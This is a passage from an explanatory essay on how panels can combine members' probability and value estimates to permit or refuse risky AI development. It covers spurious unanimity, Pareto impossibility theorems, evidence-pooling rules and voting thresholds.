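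Misuse and loss of control have no natural order, so this method can't help a panel divide a risk by cause. It suits a panel whose decision depends on one threshold, such as the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The panel could name that threshold in advance, combine members' estimates of the chance of reaching it using a median with published phantoms, and use its estimates for each cause only as advice.

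## Can people agree on an AI decision for contradictory reasons?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that panel members want the same things and disagree only about probabilities. When members also differ in their values, they can all approve a decision for reasons that contradict one another, and a vote will record this as consensus.

### A project that both sides want

Suppose a government asks two advisers, Alice and Bob, to judge its proposal for a national AI project. They are unsure whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive soon. The table gives hypothetical estimates for each adviser. Both compare the project with having no project, which counts as zero.

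| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that transformative AI arrives soon | 90% | 10% |
| Value of the project if it arrives | +9 | −11 |
| Value of the project if it doesn't | −11 | +9 |
| Expected value | +7 | +7 |

Alice and Bob each get an expected value of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11 = 7 because each thinks the good outcome has a 90% chance, but they disagree about which outcome is good.

Alice might think that if transformative AI is coming, a public body should build it under tight security instead of leaving it to competing companies. If it isn't coming, she thinks the project would waste money and leave behind a secretive agency with little to do. Bob might expect no breakthrough and like the project because it pays for computers and ordinary research that universities can't afford. He fears a breakthrough because a single government would then control it.

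Both vote yes, but their values add up to −2 whether or not transformative AI arrives. One of them will gain 9 and the other will lose 11, so the winner could not fully compensate the loser. If they ever settled on one probability, at least one of them would stop supporting the project, because Alice approves only if the chance of transformative AI is above 55% and Bob only if it is below 45%.

The total of −2 assumes that a unit of value means the same for Alice and Bob and counts equally. If the group gave Alice's values twice the weight of Bob's, the project would be worth +7 if transformative AI arrives and −13 if it doesn't, so the decision would again depend on the probability. The group therefore needs a convention for putting their values on a common scale. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1 before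 adding. If the table covers all the possible outcomes, the group would still refuse the project, because having no project scores 0.55 for each adviser, or 1.1 in total, while the project scores 1 whether or not transformative AI arrives.

### Why a group can't always follow its members' unanimous preferences

The Pareto principle is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. It seems hard to reject, but it conflicts with another attractive idea, that a group should decide as consistently as a rational person. In standard decision theory, a rational person assigns a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, a number for how much they value that outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

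Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a group could decide in this way. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also required the group to adopt any beliefs that all its members share and to obey the Pareto principle. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be dictatorial, meaning they always match one particular member's.

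Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. Mongin took a single set of members' preferences and assumed that the members and the group all maximize expected utility. To satisfy the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when every member strictly prefers one option to another, the group has to copy one member's probabilities or utilities. No group preference can satisfy the strong version, which also applies when some members prefer the option and the rest are indifferent.

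Both of Mongin's conclusions require the members' probabilities and utilities to be sufficiently independent. Without that condition, a group can sometimes avoid dictatorship. The conflict also doesn't arise if all members share the same probabilities or the same utilities.

The simplified argument below uses two people, Alice and Bob, to illustrate why the conflict arises. It assumes that some options matter to only one of them.

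1. Consider first the options whose probabilities nobody disputes, such as bets on a coin toss. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group that obeys the Pareto principle for these options must value outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, U = a × U(Alice) + b × U(Bob). Neither weight can be negative.
2. Now take a bet that gives Alice x if transformative AI arrives and costs her y if it doesn't. She accepts whenever 0.9x is greater than 0.1y. Add a tiny benefit for Bob, so that both prefer the bet. The group must then accept every such bet that Alice accepts, however tiny Bob's benefit is. If Alice's weight a is above zero, this requires the group's own probability to be at least 90%. Bets that pay Alice if transformative AI doesn't arrive show in the same way that it can be at most 90%.
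3. Bets that matter only to Bob show that if Bob's weight b is above zero, the group's probability must be 10%.
4. The group can't hold both probabilities, so one of the weights must be zero. If it is Bob's, the group has Alice's probability and Alice's values.

The strong Pareto principle rules out even this solution, because the group would have to respect Bob's preference whenever Alice is indifferent, and it can't do that if Bob's values have no weight.

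The problem remains even if members admit that they are unsure of their probabilities. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, models people who consider many probabilities possible and some more plausible than others. A group that obeys the Pareto principle must still give someone's values zero weight unless there is a probability that every member ranks as most plausible. Even a slight difference between their most plausible probabilities causes the problem.

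These theorems apply to groups that want to respect every possible unanimous preference. A group can easily approve one particular project without a dictator. If it put 80% of the weight on Alice's values, 20% on Bob's, and the chance of transformative AI at 90%, it would value the national project at +3.8. But it would then oppose some other proposals that Alice and Bob both like. Suppose a second proposal is worth +0.1 to Alice whether or not transformative AI arrives, while its value to Bob is +1 if transformative AI doesn't arrive and −5 if it does. Alice expects +0.1 and Bob expects +0.4, so both like it, but the group values it at −0.8. A permanent regulator that makes hundreds of decisions will probably face such a case, though a panel that makes a single decision may never do so.

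### Spurious unanimity

A group has to give up either the Pareto principle or the consistency of a rational individual. Mongin argues against the Pareto principle in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He calls agreement like Alice and Bob's "spurious unanimity".

Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich neighbour that is modernizing quickly. Some citizens of the poor country expect the bridge to end the old way of life and would welcome that. The rest expect only a little extra trade and convenience, and want the old way of life to survive. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the citizens agree. They all do, but Mongin thinks the organization should not treat their agreement as an argument for building it.

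He argues that anyone who decides for a group needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one, because people may not have considered an option's consequences. The organization therefore has to look at the citizens' reasons, which contradict each other. It may still decide to build the bridge, but only by accepting one side's reasons over the other's. Spurious unanimity is also not a reason to refuse to build it.

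Such cases can arise even when estimates are much closer than 90% and 10%. Mongin shows that in the standard theory, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

Mongin extends the argument to cases with no uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that a licensing law will slow AI development and strengthen the largest companies. One faction supports the law for the delay despite the added market power, while the other supports it for the market power despite the delay. Mongin would call their agreement spurious too. The argument is less convincing here because both factions will get what they expect and consider themselves better off, whereas Alice and Bob can't both be pleased with the outcome. Many ordinary political compromises resemble the licensing case.

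Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) make a similar distinction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but trades based on incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one person is mistaken.

### Which agreements should count?

Most proposed repairs keep the Pareto principle but apply it to fewer cases. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) starts with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more. Their chances can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't conclude that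 society must forbid it.

Their restricted Pareto principle covers only options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group that maximizes expected utility satisfies this principle exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities, with weights that sum to 1, and its utilities are a linear combination of its members' utilities.

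The first step of the proof helps explain how a condition about agreed probabilities can determine the way the group combines disputed ones. Suppose every member gives some event a 50% probability. One option gives a good result if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and another option does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the two options, so the group must be as well, which is possible only if the group also gives the event a 50% probability. Gilboa and colleagues then show that the group's other probabilities have to be consistent with these, and that only linear combinations of the members' probabilities are.

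With equal weights, the group would put the chance of transformative AI at 50%, value the project at −2 and refuse it. But the theorem doesn't require equal weights, or even positive ones, so a group could satisfy the condition and still copy one member unless extra conditions prevent it.

The 2013 proposal by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler counts more agreements because it lets members disagree about probabilities, as long as a single belief, if they all held it, would lead each of them to the same preference. Alice and Bob's agreement fails this test because no probability is both above 55% and below 45%. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes a related condition, under which unanimity counts only relative to beliefs that society can consider reasonable.

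### When agreement on the probability is misleading

Even agreement on a probability can be accidental. In 2020, Mongin and Marcus Pivato described a problem they called complementary ignorance, in which people agree only because each lacks information that another has. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives an abstract example, which can be adapted to AI as follows.

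An AI system produces a worrying test result. The cause could be a faulty measurement, contaminated test data or a dangerous flaw. One engineer has checked the data and ruled out contamination. Another has checked the measurement and ruled out a fault, but the two haven't spoken to each other.

| Explanation | First engineer | Second engineer | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
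| Faulty measurement | 75% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Contaminated data | 0% | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Dangerous flaw | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Each engineer thinks there is a 75% chance that the system is harmless. If both would keep it running at those odds, the restricted Pareto principle requires the group to keep it running too. But their combined evidence rules out both harmless explanations, so the flaw is certain. Pivato and Tchouante point out that anyone who knew the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle would already know enough to combine their evidence.

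Similarly, in Ord's card game, two honest estimates of 50% together prove that the third player has won. Mongin had already made a similar point with draws from an urn, and noted that people in this position can correct their estimates once they hear each other's.

In the table, geometric pooling reveals the flaw because the group gives an explanation zero probability if either engineer does. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) argues more broadly for combining probabilities geometrically and values linearly. He requires the group to update on new evidence as a rational individual would, and applies the Pareto principle only when members share all their beliefs. If the group's preferences must also depend continuously on its members' preferences, only this kind of rule meets these conditions.

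Dietrich illustrates the difference with another version of the duel, in which one man fears death and the other doesn't mind it. At first, both think the second man may have a superior weapon. Then they learn that he doesn't. Each man wants to fight before and after the news. The table shows the group's expected value for the duel, which is positive when the group favors it.

| How the group combines beliefs | Before the news | After, updating the group's old probabilities | After, pooling the men's new probabilities |
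|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −0.75 | +0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The order of pooling and updating again matters only for the linear pool, and here it reverses the group's verdict. Dietrich's theorem requires at least three possible states of the world, so it doesn't apply if the only question is whether transformative AI arrives. In the model, evidence rules out states, and ruling out one of two would answer that question.

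A panel can get much of the same benefit by having members share their evidence before they give estimates. Both engineers would then put the flaw at 100%, and any pooling formula would give the same result. Sharing evidence is also safer than relying on how the geometric pool treats zeros, which would turn one engineer's oversight into certainty about a flaw that might not exist.

Pivato and Tchouante question whether one theorem should determine both a group's beliefs and its values, since beliefs are a matter of evidence and weighing people's interests is a matter of ethics. They apply a separate version of the Pareto principle to each. For values, they use options whose outcomes depend on something like a distant decimal digit of a measurement. People with very different views of the world would still assign nearly the same probabilities to the possible digits. This version makes the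 group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities but doesn't determine the group's beliefs. A public body could likewise consult experts about probabilities and the people affected about values.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule everyone?

If Alice and Bob both want the project and know each other's reasons, an official who blocks it seems to be overriding their judgment of what is good for them. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, takes this complaint seriously but thinks its strength depends on whose interests are at stake.

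In one of Nehring's examples, two partners consider an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. It is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner thinks the first event has a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, and the other partner thinks the reverse. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9% and want to decline. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for each and 25% for success, so they should invest.

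If the partners are investing their own money, which Nehring calls a case of shared self-interest, he thinks they should decline. One reason is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. Another is that disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, so nobody is in a position to correct them. Nehring assumes that the partners already know each other's opinions, so neither is missing information that the other could supply.

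Now suppose the two are trustees who manage a child's money. This is a case of **shared responsibility**. The trustees' own wishes carry no weight, because their judgments matter only as information for a decision on the child's behalf. They have no right to make mistakes with someone else's money. Nehring argues that they may follow the combined estimate of 25% and invest, although each alone would decline.

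He admits that this is close to a paradox. A sole trustee with either partner's beliefs should decline, so the right decision for the child depends on whether one person or two are in charge. The argument is strongest when the events are independent. AI risks often aren't, so a panel has some reason to ask about the combined risk directly as well as about each part. But the central point, that people who decide for others can't justify a choice just by agreeing on it, doesn't depend on independence.

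Decisions about AI catastrophe are much more like the trustees' case. If a development could kill a tenth of humanity, almost all of the possible victims are outside any panel, company or government that approves it. Overruling the panel is not paternalistic toward those people, because they haven't expressed a preference and the members' agreement can't substitute for their consent.

The comparison is imperfect because the people who decide about AI also live with the results and may own shares in the companies. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open. If every citizen of a country supported a national AI project, their agreement would be a good reason to accept costs to themselves, such as higher taxes, but a much weaker reason to accept a risk to other countries.

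If Alice and Bob are trustees deciding for others, the total of −2 is also doubtful, because it adds up their own values. They should instead estimate how much the outcomes matter to the people affected. Their personal hopes and fears about the project are relevant only as far as those people share them.

### Recording beliefs and values separately

A panel should therefore record its members' beliefs and values separately before treating their agreement as a consensus. Each member would estimate the chance of each important scenario, rate how good or bad the proposal would be in that scenario, and give reasons. After members share their evidence and revise their answers, the organizers could check whether any single set of probabilities would lead every member to approve.

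An agreement can pass this test even if people have different reasons for it. Suppose one member supports safety testing because of cyberattacks and another because of engineered pandemics. One person could support the tests for both reasons, so the agreement passes. Alice and Bob's agreement fails because nobody could accept both of their reasons at once.

The panel need not reject a proposal that fails the test, but its members still have a disagreement to settle, and their answers may show how to improve the plan. Alice's main worry is a useless agency, so the government could promise to close the project after five years without a breakthrough. To address Bob's worry about one government controlling transformative AI, it could add independent oversight. Suppose these changes reduced each person's possible loss from 11 to 5 and left the gains at 9. The two advisers' values would then add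 up to +4 whatever happens, and both would approve at any probability between about 36% and 64%. They could still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, but their support would no longer depend on that disagreement.

The procedure has drawbacks. Coalitions often hold together because their members don't examine one another's reasons, and some useful laws might fail if they did. Checking reasons also takes time, and companies may continue the development under discussion in the meantime. The procedure also gives members more to misreport. If Alice wants the original project to pass, she can claim that her possible loss is 5 when it is really 11, and nobody can check a statement about values against the facts.

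Putting numbers on values is difficult too, but organizers can avoid it when a proposal depends mainly on one uncertain event. They can ask each member how likely the event is and at what probability they would change their mind about the proposal. Alice would answer 90% and 55%, and Bob 10% and 45%. These answers show that there is no single probability at which both would support the project, and organizers don't need to compare one person's gains with another's losses to see this. The answers wouldn't reveal a case where two factions agree on all the probabilities but want opposite effects from the same law. Organizers would have to read the members' written reasons to find that out.

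## Must the group settle on a single probability?

The procedures described so far assume that each member can state a probability of catastrophe, and most produce a single probability for the group. Some critics of AI forecasting think these numbers are too weak to guide public decisions. Other researchers would keep the numbers but also report how little is known, or would keep all the estimates instead of merging them.

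### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has such a model of how AI and its governance will develop.

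That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records give little help in deciding which forecaster to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, a group would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

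They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the logarithmic score heavily penalizes anyone who gives a very low probability to something that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the top of their range. The scoring argument is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

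Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a skeptic has no reason to accept "experts guessed 10%" as one. Methods for estimating the risk have not improved much since. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still describes the methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios as limited.

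### Why a decision remains

Officials who decline to estimate a risk still have to permit or refuse the development. In the running example, the benefit is worth accepting up to a 3% chance of catastrophe. If officials care only about expected deaths, permission makes sense only if the risk is below 3%, and refusal only if it is above, so either decision relies on a judgment about the risk even if nobody writes it down. People exposed to the risk are also owed an explanation, so officials have to justify permission as well as refusal.

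Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities in policy partly because the alternative is vague language. One person may call a risk "negligible" when another would put it at one in fifty. Numbers don't remove this problem entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

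Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also help if the risk is high.

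Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) lists measures that people with very different estimates could support, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. It also recommends some measures that they could not all support. Releasing models openly, for example, would promote competition but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The essay acknowledges this and advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

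*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* also doesn't need a precise probability, but it reaches a more worried conclusion. It argues that precautions are urgent if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. All five members of the example panel could accept that premise, because someone can lack confidence that humanity would survive a technology without expecting it to be fatal. But the argument doesn't specify which precautions to take. Policies that suit everyone are worth adopting first, but the group must still decide whether a particular system may go ahead when some estimates favor it and others don't.

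### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn thinks a single number hides whether an expert's uncertainty comes from randomness or from ignorance.

The brief's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls **belief**. At most four sides can have a star, so the **plausibility** of rolling one is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

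An expert's view of AI catastrophe can be written in the same way, as three shares that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other measures follow from these shares:

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, Probability = C/(C + N)

Two experts can give the same probability and mean very different things by it.

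| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

Suppose two experts each put the probability of catastrophe at about 25%. The first claims to know everything relevant, while the second has almost no evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. New research could easily change the second expert's estimate, so a policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell how useful it would be to wait for more evidence.

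The three shares can also help show what groups disagree about. Lohn gives the estimates in the adversarial collaboration as 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group, rather than the 0.12% and 20% used earlier. The skeptics' view could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these shares, so this is only a possibility. Their written arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

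The formula for probability is a convention. It ignores the unknown part, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would resemble the evidence already seen. Splitting the unknown part equally between the two outcomes instead would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 49.9%.

### Combining conflicting experts

Lohn describes two rules for combining the views of experts who have independent evidence. Both multiply each share of one expert's view by each share of the other's. Suppose the two views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

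1. Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
2. Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
3. They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to 100%, which gives catastrophe 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3% and its plausibility is 32%.

These results depend on how the analyst interprets the experts' answers. An expert who is "15% certain" of catastrophe might mean that the other 85% is evidence against it, or that they don't know. An analyst can also discount the experts, for example by treating each as 30% reliable and assigning the other 70% to ignorance.

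| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Geometric pool | 5.2% | 75% |

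The differences are much larger for the example panel, whose credences are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. If the rest of each member's answer represents ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 47%. If it represents evidence against catastrophe, the rule gives about one in 130 million, although no member's estimate is below one in 1,000. The rule then treats every estimate below 50% as new evidence of safety, so, like multiplicative pooling, it counts shared evidence several times. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests applying the geometric pool to all three shares.

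The example of the two engineers with the worrying test result shows how much the treatment of conflict matters. Each had ruled out one harmless explanation and put the probability of a dangerous flaw at 25%. Dempster's rule makes the flaw certain, while Yager's rule gives it a belief of 6.25% and counts the rest as ignorance. Dempster's answer is right if both engineers checked properly, but Yager's is safer if one of them might have made a mistake.

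Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. Experts also have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and all three are attempts to quantify something nobody knows. Lohn defends the method mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly, rather than as a more accurate one.

The method also leaves the decision open. With the view [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a developer could point to a belief of 0.1% and an opponent to a plausibility of 99.7%, and both would be reporting the same assessment correctly. Still, Lohn's practical advice is easy to follow. Officials would keep asking for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

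### Keeping the whole range

A group can also keep its members' estimates separate and consider all of them when it decides. The example panel's estimates range from 0.1% to 40%. Permitting the development would save an expected net 23.2 million lives under the lowest estimate and lead to an expected net loss of 296 million under the highest.

| Rule | Net lives saved by permission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
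| Judge by the worst case | −296 million | Refuse |
| Judge by the best case | +23.2 million | Permit |
| Give the two cases equal weight | −136 million | Refuse |
| Change course only if every estimate favors it | −296 million to +23.2 million | Keep the status quo |

Under the worst-case rule, the member at 40% decides alone. The other four could all lower their estimates to zero without affecting the result. Under the best-case rule, the member at 0.1% has the same power.

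The worst-case rule favors refusal here only because everyone agrees about the benefit. Suppose the five members think a different disaster of the same size has a 5% chance without the development and a 2% chance with it. A sixth member joins who thinks the AI is harmless but puts the chance of the other disaster at 50% without the development and 5% with it. The worst estimate for permission is now 42%, from the member who fears the AI most, and the worst for refusal is 50%, so the rule favors permission. The member who gives the most alarming estimate for either option can therefore decide the outcome.

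The panel could use a weighted mix of the worst and best cases, which economists call the Hurwicz rule. In this example, it would permit the development if the worst case has less than 7.3% of the weight, and refuse it if the weight is higher. Members would then argue about the weight instead of the risk, and the three in the middle would still have no influence. Exaggeration would also become useful again. With equal weights, the mix amounts to a risk of about 20%, and the member whose estimate is 40% can raise the mix to that figure by reporting 79.9%.

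*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) shows that such weights are hard to avoid. Suppose a rule ranks all the options consistently and puts one option above another whenever every estimate does. Given a mild technical condition, the rule is equivalent to scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, though the weight may differ between options. This also applies to adopting a single probability. For this decision, using the panel's median of 2% is equivalent to giving the worst case 4.8% of the weight, and using the panel's average of 10.52% is equivalent to giving it 26%.

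### When the status quo decides

Requiring every estimate to favor a change seems to avoid this choice of weight. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) discusses a well-known version of this rule by Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues, which ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every plausible belief, including averages of people's beliefs. The paper notes that this leaves some policies unranked. The example panel would agree on permission only if the benefit were above 40 percentage points, and on refusal only if it were below 0.1 percentage points. Between those values, the existing arrangement continues.

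The outcome then depends on what counts as the default. If developers need approval first, the member at 40% can block them, but if they may proceed until someone stops them, the member at 0.1% can block any restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), accept that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted but say such restrictions need a stronger justification because the harm has not yet occurred. This makes freedom to develop the default. Someone who thinks nobody may expose others to a serious risk without their consent would choose the opposite default, given the same estimates.

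In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski also points out that a society that always defers to the status quo may never learn whether an innovation works. Manski explores trying different policies on parts of a population and adjusting as results arrive. This could work for a medical AI system that a few hospitals can test, but not for a system whose failure during a trial would affect everyone.

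### When each member has a range

Members may also be unsure of their own estimates. In Danan and colleagues' model, each person has a range of plausible probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is better throughout that range. In their example, the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under a policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government at 40% to 60%. If the European Commission must respect every preference the two governments share, it may use only probabilities that both consider plausible, from 40% to 50%.

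This result is more encouraging than the earlier theorems, which required people to agree on one exact probability. But if the ranges don't overlap, the group can again respect all such unanimous preferences only by giving someone's values no weight. As before, this assumes that the members' values are sufficiently independent.

The overlap is hard to achieve for AI. Suppose each member of the example panel accepts any figure up to ten times higher or lower than their own. The lowest member's range ends at 1% and the highest member's starts at 4%, so the two ranges don't overlap. They would first meet, at 2%, if members accepted figures up to twenty times higher or lower.

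This approach also rewards people who claim to be certain. If the British government insisted on exactly 45%, the Commission would have to use 45%, however open-minded the French were. Danan and colleagues say such a person forces their "certitude" on society.

They also study a weaker principle, which covers only choices between options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. Under this principle, the group may use any weighted average of the probabilities that members consider plausible, so the Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%. The principle works even when members' ranges don't overlap, but it gives little guidance, since it permits any figure from 0.1% to 40% for the example panel.

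If members judge by the worst case, they can agree for conflicting reasons even when they share a range of estimates. An earlier working paper, *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014), describes a hypothetical country whose fishing and technology industries both expect the sea to warm by two to four degrees. The fishing industry supports an expensive project to protect the fish because it fears four degrees of warming. The technology industry supports the project because it will get the contract. If a treaty let the fishermen use a neighbor's safe waters, they would stop supporting the project, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

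### People who reserve judgment

Some people can't say whether a proposal is better than the status quo. The usual Pareto principle doesn't cover them, because it applies only when everyone has a preference. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider a principle for such cases, under which the group should not say that one option is at least as good as another unless at least one member is prepared to say so.

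This modest-sounding requirement leads to a severe impossibility. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth zero to both. In one state of the world the reform is worth +30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other it is the reverse. Both put the chance of the first state between 20% and 80%. At 80% Ann expects +10 from the reform, and at 20% she expects −50, so she reserves judgment. Bob expects −50 at 80% and +10 at 20%, so he does too. Since neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, the group is not allowed to say so. But their values add up to −40 in both states, so a group that counts them equally has to prefer the status quo.

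Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem is general when members' values are sufficiently independent. A group can then obey the principle only if one person's values decide or everyone whose values count has the same exact probability, not just the same range. Ann and Bob's shared hesitation is another false agreement, because each is thinking of a different part of the range.

The principle becomes workable if it covers only options that members value in the same way. For every combination of one plausible probability from each member, the group must then keep at least one weighted average of those probabilities. If two members' ranges are 0.1% to 1% and 10% to 40%, any single figure between 1% and 10% meets this requirement. But if both members consider anything from 1% to 10% plausible, the group has to keep that whole range. A single number can therefore be a compromise between ranges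 that don't overlap, but it can't replace a range that every member considers plausible.

People can also be unsure of their values. A panel member might not know whether extinction is ten times or a thousand times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies this case, assuming everyone knows the probabilities. Here the principle doesn't produce a dictator, provided there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under every set of values they consider plausible. For each combination of its members' possible values, the group must instead keep a weighted sum of those values. If all the members consider both "ten times" and "a thousand times" plausible, the group can't discard either. For AI the probabilities are in doubt as well, so this more favorable result applies only once the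 group has settled them.

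## What rule should turn estimates into permission or refusal?

A panel has to permit or refuse the development whether or not it pools its members' estimates. To decide, it needs a limit on acceptable risk and a rule for how many members must judge the risk to be below that limit.

### The break-even probability

Let B be the benefit if the development goes well, L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of a catastrophe. If refusing counts as zero, proceeding has a positive expected value when

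(1 − p)B − pL > 0, which means p < B/(B + L)

If the loss is 30 times the benefit, the limit is 1/31, or 3.2%. The running example had a limit of 3% because its benefit, a three-point cut in another risk, counted even if the AI caused a catastrophe. Counting the benefit only if there is no catastrophe makes little difference when the limit is this low.

As before, the example panel stops the development if it uses the linear pool (10.52%) and goes ahead if it uses the geometric pool (2.3%) or the median (2%). The next table shows how the limit depends on the ratio of loss to benefit.

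| Loss divided by benefit | Limit | Members whose estimate is below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0999% | 0 |

At a ratio of 100, all three formulas lead to refusal. At 1,000, even the member who puts the risk at 0.1% refuses, though only just. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations could defend a ratio far above 1,000, so a panel that agrees on the formula may still disagree completely about the limit.

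### Counting votes

Suppose all five members accept the 3.2% limit, and each votes to proceed if their own estimate is below it. The development passes by three votes to two. With an odd number of members, majority voting always gives the same result as the median rule, because a majority of the estimates are below the limit exactly when the middle one is. If permission needs k votes, the development passes exactly when the kth lowest estimate is below the limit.

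| Votes needed, out of five | Deciding estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | Proceed |
| Three (majority) | 2% | Proceed |
| Four (two-thirds) | 10% | Refuse |
| Five (unanimity) | 40% | Refuse |

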